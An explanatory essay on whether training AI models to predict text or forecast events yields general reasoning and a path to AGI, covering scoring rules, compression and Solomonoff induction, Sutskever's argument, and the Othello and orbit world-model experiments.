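# Whether training AI systems to predict yields general reasoning and a path to artificial general intelligence

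## What is claimed and how it can be tested

Prediction-optimised training scores an AI model only on how well it predicts something it has not yet seen, such as the next word of a text or the outcome of an election. Every large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict text. More recently, researchers have begun training these models to forecast real events. Some of these researchers suspect that a machine good enough at forecasting would have to reason well about almost everything, and that training for prediction could therefore be a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at any mental task.

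The best-known statement about prediction and intelligence comes from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. On 28 February 2026 he wrote, "Prediction of the future is the best measure of intelligence" (reproduced by Dataconomy). He had said much the same in 2025 while promoting Grok 4's results on FutureX, a live benchmark of future prediction (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and machine forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench, makes a more modest claim. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger call forecasting a "valuable proxy for general intelligence" because an accurate forecast takes data gathering, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking and the ability to combine them. Haifeng Xu, whose lab runs a rival benchmark called Prophet Arena, describes it in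 a University of Chicago article as "like an IQ test for LLMs" (large language models). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper behind his benchmark, adds that forecasting avoids the problem of older tests leaking into training data, because the answers to questions about future events are not yet known. The idea has enough standing that a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, was titled *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*.

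Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, a small language model specialised in forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, they write that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and revise its picture of the world correctly as evidence comes in. They call these long-standing challenges in the pursuit of general intelligence, and they think that scaling up forecasting training "may lead to emergent improvements in such capabilities".

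### Three readings

Claims that link prediction to general intelligence vary in strength. The strongest is that prediction training is sufficient, so scaling it up far enough will produce AGI. A weaker claim is that prediction training improves general ability when developers add it to the rest of a model's training. The weakest claim concerns measurement rather than training. It is that systems that reason well also forecast well, so a forecasting score is evidence of general ability, however the system acquired it.

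Musk, Bastani and colleagues, and Xu describe prediction as an indicator, while Chandak and colleagues say it may be an ingredient. None of them says that prediction is sufficient. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), an overview of research on world models, comes closer to that claim. A world model is an internal representation of how a system works, good enough to give right answers in situations unlike those seen in training. The overview argues that language modelling, world modelling and learning how to act can all come out of a single predictive framework, with no separate objective for each. But it concedes that language models get better at predicting the consequences of actions when developers train them explicitly on records of actions and what followed.

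Evidence for the indicator reading does not by itself support the stronger readings. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that the most successful recipe in forecasting tournaments so far has been an off-the-shelf model, such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5, plus software that gathers relevant context for each question. To the company's knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained those models to forecast. If that is right, their forecasting skill is a by-product of other training, which fits the indicator reading well but does not show how forecasting training would affect other abilities.

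Each reading calls for its own test. To test the indicator reading, a researcher can check whether, across many models, those with good forecasting scores also do well on unrelated tests. To test the ingredient reading, a researcher needs to compare one model before and after forecasting training on tasks outside that training, and ideally also compare it with a copy that received the same amount of some other training. No single experiment could settle the sufficiency reading except building artificial general intelligence this way, but researchers can split the claim into premises and test those.

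### What the model predicts

Prediction-optimised training comes in three main kinds, which differ in what the model has to predict.

Language models are pre-trained to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training slightly raises the probability of the one that actually came next. The model gets immediate feedback at every position in the text, and there is an enormous amount of text. But because people wrote that text, a model that predicted it perfectly would have learned what people write, including their mistakes.

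Event forecasting, also called judgmental forecasting, means giving probabilities or answers to questions in ordinary language about events that have not yet happened. For example, Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news reports, including one about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko). The usual training method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and a forecast, and a program rewards it according to what happened. The answer doesn't depend on what anybody wrote beforehand, so in principle a model could learn to be right where people are wrong. But feedback is much scarcer. Each question resolves only once, often after weeks or months, and *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes the outcomes as "very noisy (and delayed)".

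The oldest kind of prediction deals with numerical series such as temperatures, prices and unemployment rates. There are now large general-purpose models for this too. *Time Series in the Age of Large Models*, a 2026 workshop, reports that such models have shown promise on single series but that most practical problems need more context, including text. A model that only extends a series has little need to reason about why the values change, and the case for general reasoning rests mostly on the other two kinds of prediction.

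### Scoring a forecast

Musk's 2026 post was a reply to a story about Grok that shows why predictions need to be scored carefully. On 25 February, The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots to name a single day for a hypothetical American strike on Iran. Grok answered 28 February, the day the strikes began. ChatGPT answered 1 March and then 3 March, Gemini gave a window from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March, and Claude answered 7 or 8 March. Together, the four chatbots covered every day from 28 February to 8 March except 2 March, so strikes beginning on almost any day in that period would have made one of them look accurate. The newspaper wrote that the match did not validate the model's reasoning.

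A better test asks for probabilities, on many questions, and scores all of them. The standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one yes/no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, the model gave the Los Angeles Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning baseball's next World Series. The Dodgers won, so the forecast scores (0.216 − 1)² = 0.615. Had they lost, it would have scored 0.216² = 0.047. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 0, so 0.615 looks dreadful. Yet 21.6% was the highest chance Grok gave any team, and it may well have been a sensible number. A single Brier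 score says almost nothing about the forecaster.

The reason for squaring the error is that it makes honesty pay. Suppose the true probability is π and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π)

and this is smallest when p equals π. A score with that property is a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks it. If the Dodgers' true chance was 21.6%, an honest forecaster would be off by 0.339 on average, and one who flatly said 0% would be off by only 0.216, so training on that measure would teach a model to round everything down to "no". The logarithmic score used in next-token prediction is proper as well.

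The formula's second term, π(1 − π), is the irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the information available at the time. For the Dodgers it is 0.169. Because of this term, a model can make an excellent forecast and still receive a bad score.

Questions with no fixed list of answers need a variant of the scoring rule. Chandak and colleagues have the model give its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. A right guess scores 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one scores −q². Higher is better, and setting q to 0 scores 0 either way. With q at 30%, a right guess scores 0.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09. If the guess has probability π of being right and the model reports q = π, its expected score is π², so the rule rewards choosing the most likely answer as well as stating confidence truthfully.

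Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. It is desirable, but it doesn't require knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows nothing about baseball can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of the thirty major-league teams a 3.3% chance of winning the World Series every year. That person would also average a Brier score of 0.032, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on ForecastBench in October 2025. The two scores aren't comparable because they come from different sets of questions, and the baseball questions are easier, since "no" is nearly always right. Bastani and colleagues adjust their Brier scores for question difficulty for this reason.

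Waiting months for each score would make training impractically slow. Researchers instead ask about events whose outcomes are already known but which happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Information about the outcome can still reach the model through the question, the news articles supplied with it or the training data, a problem called leakage. The cutoff can also be unclear. The developers of Qwen3, the model behind OpenForecaster, did not publish one, and the models most often gave October 2023 or June 2024 when asked. Chandak and colleagues tested only on events from May 2025 onwards, after the model's release.

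The last term is transfer, which means improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Better forecasts on questions drawn from newspapers the model never trained on show a small degree of transfer, while better answers in a chemistry exam show much more. The kind of improvement also matters. OpenForecaster's calibration improved on several standard exams, but a model can learn to report lower confidence without learning more about the subject.

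### General reasoning and AGI

"General reasoning" here means performance across unrelated tasks, including new ones. This definition is deliberately minimal because psychologists still disagree about fuller ones. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that cognitive scientists have produced divergent and often incompatible models of intelligence, that AI research has inherited the confusion, and that people then treat a benchmark score as if it were intelligence itself. This warning applies equally to forecasting benchmarks.

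Definitions of AGI also differ in how much they require a system to act, which matters a great deal for a machine that only predicts. The Independent's *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI* (2025), reporting Musk's announcement that September, explained the term as matching or surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its question about when the first general AI system will arrive, goes further and requires, among other things, that the system be able to assemble a model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.

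A system that returned an excellent probability for any question, and did nothing else, might come close to meeting the first definition, depending on whether planning a project counts as a cognitive task. It would not meet OpenAI's definition, because it is not autonomous, and it could not build the car.

### What the strong reading assumes

For prediction training to be sufficient for AGI, five things must all be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one third. The weaker readings require less. The indicator reading requires only a reliable link between forecasting scores and other abilities, and the ingredient reading requires a training signal good enough to teach something that transfers.

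1. Good prediction requires general intelligence. The skills that Bastani and colleagues list are plausibly what a person needs in order to forecast well. A machine might get there by a narrower route, for instance by looking up how often similar things happened in the past, and then even a superb score would not imply general reasoning.

2. Training finds understanding and not shortcuts. Even if the best possible predictor has to understand the world, training may settle for something cheaper that scores nearly as well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when its prompt included the current forecast from a prediction market (a site where people bet on events), mostly copied it.

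3. Real outcomes carry enough signal. On a yes/no question, bad reasoning has a fair chance of landing on the right answer and earning the reward. Some of what happens is also unpredictable for anyone, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows where that ceiling lies.

4. The skill transfers. A model that has become better at forecasting elections and court rulings has to become better at mathematics, programming and problems nobody has posed before, or at least at a good share of them.

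5. A predictor can be turned into an agent. On any definition of AGI that requires acting, something has to set goals, decide which questions to ask, choose among the options and carry out the choice. Forecasting training directly rewards none of this. A model may estimate very well what would happen if a firm cut its prices, and the firm still has to think of asking, and then decide.

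## Does accurate prediction require general intelligence?

The main argument that good prediction requires general intelligence is older than language models and starts from data compression. To shrink a file without losing information, a program has to exploit regularities in it, and predictors also need regularities.

### Prediction as compression

Language models train on the logarithmic score, or log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2, 3 bits for probability 1/8, and zero for probability 1.

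These are bits of storage in the ordinary sense. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and repeats this to the end of the text. If the text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the final piece has a width of 1/16. Specifying a number inside it takes about 4 bits, 1 for the first token and 3 for the second. Anyone with that number and the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly. Minimising log loss is therefore the same task as maximising compression, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that standard language model training already has maximum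 compression as its objective.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review from Google DeepMind, that a predictor reaches the lowest expected loss when its probabilities match those of the process that generated the data. The remaining loss is the entropy of the source, which is the equivalent, for text, of irreducible uncertainty.

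Some researchers treat compression as equivalent to intelligence. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces the history of this idea, which is the premise of the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a file of Wikipedia text as far as possible. But a language model's loss doesn't count the space that the model's own parameters take up, and neither does *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that scores models as text compressors. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that when parameters are counted, large pre-trained models compress worse than standard compression algorithms. When parameters aren't counted, a model can get a low loss on a text by memorising it, so a low loss is much better evidence that the model has found regularities if the text is new to it.

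### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described a predictor that is in a precise sense the best possible. It considers every computer program and keeps the ones whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each of these gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. The weighted programs then vote on what comes next. In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is

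M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far is 010101, and only two programs fit. One repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints 010101 and then 1s forever, and is 16 bits long (both lengths are invented). Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁶, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the predictor gives a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%, that the next digit is 0. If it is 1 instead, the data rules out the first program, leaving only the second. The scheme gives more weight to simple explanations but keeps complicated ones until the data contradicts them.

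Its guarantee covers any data that comes from a process a computer could simulate, including a random one. Call the true process μ, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That program is one of those that vote, with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). So M gives any string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. In terms of compression, Solomonoff's predictor never needs more than about K(μ) extra bits compared with someone who knew the true process from the start, however long the data runs. The bound on prediction error follows from this:

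expected total of (M's probability − true probability)² ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

where the total runs over every possible symbol at every step, forever.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 693. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, each prediction that is off by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to that total. The predictor can therefore be that far off on at most about 35,000 steps, on average, in an infinite sequence, after which it has in effect learned the process. This result assumes that the data comes from some computable probability distribution, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a very weak assumption.

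A perfect general predictor would learn grammar from a pile of letters and orbital mechanics from a list of planetary positions, with no preparation for either. Judged by the range of what it could learn, it would show as much general reasoning as prediction can display. It is hard to deny that it would be intelligent in this sense, but applying that conclusion to existing predictors is problematic.

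### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known informal version of this argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release (transcribed in Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text to compress its statistical correlations really well, even though it may seem to learn only the correlations.

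His example was a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the next word. To do that well, it must have followed the plot and weighed the clues.

Sutskever made the point more generally in another interview that year, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He thought that people's behaviour comes from thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could deduce all of those from next-token prediction. He also told Patel that AGI would quite likely take a somewhat different form, probably one that combined several older ideas, and he did not claim that next-token prediction was enough to reach it.

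The argument depends on three premises. The first is that text contains the products of every kind of thinking. The second is that a predictor can reach the lowest possible loss on text only by modelling that thinking. The third is that training brings real models close to that loss.

### Whether text records every kind of thinking

*Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential 2020 essay, argues that accurate prediction requires general intelligence because people's writing constantly relies on logic, causality and the permanence of objects without explaining them, and a model must learn all of these to predict the writing well.

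Text also carries a surprising amount of information about things outside it. Sutskever pointed out to Huang that networks trained only on text represent red as more similar to orange than to blue. He thought such information leaks into text slowly, so networks need far more words to learn it than the roughly one billion he estimated a person hears in a lifetime. He thought they could learn the same thing faster from pictures, but he did not think that relying on text made some things impossible to learn.

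Perfect prediction implies general ability only when the things being predicted are general, so the variety of the text is essential. Genewein and colleagues show why with a mathematical account of training. Suppose a network is trained on sequences from many sources, such as coins with different biases, and its parameters are then frozen. To keep its loss low on a new coin, it must work out the bias from the flips so far. The network with the lowest possible loss does this by Bayes' rule, weighting each source in its training data by how well it fits those flips. Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case, in which the sources are all the computable processes. But a network trained only on coins could reach the lowest possible loss and be useless at everything else.

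Internet text is varied, but it has gaps that better prediction cannot fill. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post on what training on text can achieve in the limit, argues that text often doesn't determine what caused it. For example, many hypotheses about human psychology fit the same noisy writing by millions of authors, and even perfect Bayesian inference might leave the model unsure which one is right. A model limited to a fixed set of documents cannot run experiments to settle such questions, as scientists do.

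The other gap is that an ideal text predictor matches what people write, whether or not it is true. After "5 + 4 =", the most likely token is 9, which is also correct. But the internet contains no solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The most likely text after "The solution to alignment is:" is therefore not a solution, even if the model somehow had one. Starting the prompt like a textbook published in 2050 doesn't help much, because such a passage on today's internet most probably comes from a discussion of prompts or a very unusual forum.

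Patel had raised a similar worry, that a model which predicts people can only match them. Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could be asked what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, and that it might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data even if no such person exists. The blog post gives some reason to doubt that this would work for knowledge nobody has. But human-level AGI doesn't depend on this kind of extrapolation. According to the post, the mental processes behind web text are presumably enough for human-level general intelligence, though it leaves open whether a model can recover them.

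Event forecasting closes the second gap because forecasts are scored against real outcomes. The difficulty about causes remains, because a forecaster that only observes events doesn't run experiments either.

### Whether the lowest loss requires modelling the thinking

If there are six suspects when the detective announces the murderer, a model with no idea who did it gives each a probability of 1/6, and its loss on the name is 2.6 bits. A model that has learned the conventions of the genre, such as that the most obvious suspect is usually innocent, might give the right name a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 1.6 bits. A model that has solved the case has a loss close to zero. Genre conventions therefore reduce the loss by 1 bit without any detective work. Eliminating the remaining 1.6 bits without solving the case is harder, at least when the novel is new to the model and reveals the murderer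 only through its clues.

The premise seems right for the lowest possible loss, if "modelling the thinking" means reaching the same answers as the reasoning in the text. The predictor need not reason the way people do. Solomonoff's predictor, for example, finds its answers by trying every program.

A machine with limited computing power may need concepts that an unlimited one could do without. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes this point using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by running the rules, but a limited one can't run them far enough and does better by learning which shapes emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave. This helps Sutskever's case, because it suggests that limited computing power may lead real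 models to form useful abstractions even when the underlying process is simple.

Limits on computation can also make structure undetectable. A short program produces the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but no efficient predictor without the secret key can distinguish that output from random noise. The lowest loss a real machine could reach is therefore higher than that of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and reaching it might require different knowledge. Whether that knowledge amounts to general reasoning depends on which shortcuts work, and no theorem settles this for human text.

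### Whether training approaches the lowest loss

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. Computing the correct weights would require determining which of infinitely many programs eventually output the data, and no procedure can do that in every case.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be both simple and nearly universal. He considered sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate, and said a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

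For any computable predictor, there is a computable binary sequence whose every symbol it predicts wrongly. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, the second is the opposite of its guess after seeing the first, and so on. The program that generates this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip each guess.

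Every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. It follows, as Legg proved, that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. Legg also proved that predictors with complexity only slightly above n can learn all of these sequences.

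The theorem doesn't quite imply that AI systems have to be enormous, though they are. In the same paper, Legg also proves that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence that is feasible to compute. His definition of feasible is very generous, allowing up to 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol. After seeing n symbols, the program runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one that fits. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to generate.

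The short program is impractical because, after only 100 symbols, it would need about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps to predict the next one. For real-world data, the obstacle to universal prediction is computing time rather than any need for complexity. A trained network partly avoids this problem by doing much of the computation in advance and storing the results in its parameters. That may explain why the network is large, though Legg gives a different reason.

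The theorem also shows only that complexity is necessary for powerful prediction. A long file of random digits is complex but predicts nothing. So the theorem neither shows that a large network is a powerful predictor nor rules out that a short training program could produce one. Legg's last result, which bears most directly on learned systems, is that beyond a certain complexity no formal system can prove the full power of a given predictor. He estimated this limit at around 1,000 bits. The development of very general predictors has since become mainly experimental, as he concluded it would have to.

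Theory cannot guarantee that training gets close to the lowest loss. Genewein and colleagues note that a network reaches it only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training finds that predictor. In practice, neither condition holds exactly. They cite Falck and colleagues, who found that leading language models systematically violate a rule that Bayesian predictors must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

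*Scaling Hypothesis*, which mostly defends the argument, lists other ways training could fall short. There might not be enough text for models to learn subtle things like logic from noisy data. Models might need to be vastly larger, or might use their capacity to learn more and more facts. The essay also acknowledges that before large models succeeded, the case for training on prediction felt like "a magic trick", comparable to AIXI, an agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to solve AI, but only in theory.

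### The weight problem

Even if training does reduce the loss steadily, very little of the loss depends on reasoning. Take a text of 1,000 tokens that costs a model 3,000 bits in all, and suppose that one token depends on a chain of reasoning, like the name of the murderer. The model gives it a probability of 1/16, so it costs 4 bits. If the model learns to reason its way to the answer and gives it a probability of 1, it saves those 4 bits, and the total falls to 2,996. The improvement is about 0.13%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

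Estimates in *Scaling Hypothesis* show the same imbalance. A predictor with no knowledge of text needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and learning spelling and which words go together reduces it to below 3. Later gains are smaller. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" wastes 1 bit, which averages less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors such as describing a person as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

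Collobert and colleagues noted in 2011 that human subjects, who could draw on everything they knew about the language and the world, predicted text only about 0.2 bits per character better than simple models that count short runs of letters.

The essay's reply is that "the last bits are deepest". A model learns the easy patterns first because they save the most bits, and after that it can improve only by learning the harder ones. Suppose 2,500 of the 3,000 bits are irreducible because they reflect choices by the writer that nobody could have predicted. At most 500 bits can then be saved, and the 4 bits of reasoning are 0.8% of them. Once the model has saved all but 20 of those 500, the same 4 bits are a fifth of what is left.

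The mechanics of training support this up to a point. For each token, training raises the score of the right answer with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. A token predicted at 99% gets a push of 0.01, while the token that needs reasoning, predicted at 1/16, gets 0.94. Such tokens may be only one in a thousand, but the easy tokens around them soon have little effect on training. Unpredictable tokens also produce large pushes, which tend to cancel out over many texts but add noise.

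So the small share of the total does not by itself show that training will neglect reasoning. But some of the remaining improvement in prediction comes from names, dates and half-remembered quotations, which a model can memorise. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) makes the general point that the training objective requires the model to keep all the information useful for prediction, but lets it predict from memorised passages and surface correlations.

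The other problem is that training might take too long. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post about scaling, considers the possibility that most of the abilities people associate with AGI appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss towards the entropy of text. That reduction might be too small to detect without far larger test sets. In that case, enough training would produce general intelligence, but this fact would be of no practical use.

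### Better predictors and ideal ones

Suppose two models each need 3,000 bits to encode the 1,000-token text. One then learns to solve the murder, which reduces its total by 4 bits, while the other memorises some place names and stock phrases, which reduces its total by 10. The second is now the better predictor, although the first has learned more about reasoning. The ideal predictor would do both, so the example is consistent with the claim that the ideal predictor is intelligent. But it doesn't follow that a better predictor is more intelligent, which is the claim that matters for training.

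*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) turns this into a theorem about predictors that come very close to the ideal without matching it. Suppose the ideal predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to some situation, after which every symbol follows a fixed rule. A copy of the ideal predictor that replaces its next 1,000 predictions in that situation with coin flips loses at most 1 extra bit on each. Because the situation is so improbable, the total expected loss rises by no more than 0.001 bits, even though all 1,000 predictions are worthless when the situation does occur.

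In general, a predictor whose expected loss is within η bits of the ideal can have an extra squared error of the order of η/w on a task that makes up a share w of the training mixture. Averaged over all tasks in proportion to their shares, the extra error is at most about 0.7η. A model can thus look nearly perfect on average and still fail badly on rare, complicated tasks, which are often the ones people have in mind when they talk about general intelligence. The result is new, and Li and Teng used AI tools to draft the proofs before checking them, but the coin-flip construction is easy to verify by hand. Because the construction is a worst case, it shows that a model with near-ideal loss can fail this way, not that trained models do. Li and Teng suggest raising a family of tasks to a share λ of the training data, which reduces the extra error on that family to the order of η/λ.

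Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same data arranged in different orders. Some orders gave a worse training loss but better performance on tasks unlike the training data. Their explanation is that the harder arrangement made the model extract more structure, which it could reuse on other tasks.

Sutskever made the stronger claim when he told Huang that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text. By November 2025 he was stressing that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," in an interview Patel (2025) published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. This is compatible with his original argument about ideal prediction, but it suggests that real models' predictions had improved faster than their generality.

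Reasoning affects the score more in event forecasting than in text prediction, because a question about an election involves no spelling or grammar to predict. But a forecasting score can still improve greatly through better base rates, with no change in how well the forecaster reasons about any particular event. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 10% of a large set of yes/no questions. A forecaster who always says 50% has an average log loss of 1 bit per question, while one who always says 10% has an average loss of 0.47 bits. Knowing the base rate removes more than half of the loss, and part of the remainder is irreducible.

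## Does a good predictor understand what it predicts?

A forecaster who relies on a base rate can score as well as one who understands the events, as long as the base rate holds. Similarly, an AI system can predict familiar cases well with either a world model or a shortcut, which is a rule that exploits a regularity in the training data without capturing what produces it. Only a world model keeps predicting well when the situation changes, so testing a system in changed situations separates the two.

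Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, built a very small example. A network reads a string of symbols in which a "trigger" symbol appears twice, and it has to predict what follows the second trigger, which is always the symbol that followed the first. But every training string has the same amount of filler before each trigger, so the answer is also the middle symbol of the string. A network can therefore get every training string right by copying the middle symbol, but it will fail once the two stretches of filler differ in length. Finding the earlier trigger and copying the symbol after it works in both cases.

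Researchers can't tell these two networks apart by their accuracy on the training data. They have to test them in a changed situation or look inside them, and the best experiments do both.

### The Othello experiments

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained it only on 20 million games of random legal moves, and gave it neither the rules nor the board.

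On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

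A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the changed board. Over 1,000 cases the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. On another 1,000 boards, unlike any in training because no legal game can reach them, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

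A nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it might have computed the board instead of reading it from the model, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) mostly resolved this doubt by showing that linear probes work almost perfectly if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Much of the board is predictable without working out any flips, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement against a tougher baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The linear probe reached 99% accuracy and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout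 when trained on the game.

There is good evidence that prediction training can produce a world model, at least for Othello, a world with 64 squares, fixed rules and no noise. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the broader claim that "LLMs build world models", which he connected to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments show that the network uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves, and that calling this representation a world model doesn't justify any wider claim.

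### The orbit experiment

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

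They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a network with 109 million parameters on the 20 billion tokens this produced. On solar systems outside its training data, the network's R² (the share of the variation it accounted for) was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine how to treat new cases, so the way a model generalises from them reveals its assumptions. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of that state, trained a separate copy of the network on each,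 and compared the copies' outputs on new orbits. If the network had organised what it learned around the state, orbits in similar states would have received similar outputs. Often they didn't, and orbits in very different states received similar ones.

They also tested gravity directly. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output the force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran its predictions through symbolic regression, software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19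 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A very simple method that had access to the true state recovered Newton's law on all five.

Symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any numbers, so the strange formulas mean little on their own. But they disagree with each other, which suggests the network was not applying any single law.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's full path of 450 points, with the force given at 10 of them, and had to predict the values at the rest without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to them was Newton's, although his law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now several generations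 old.

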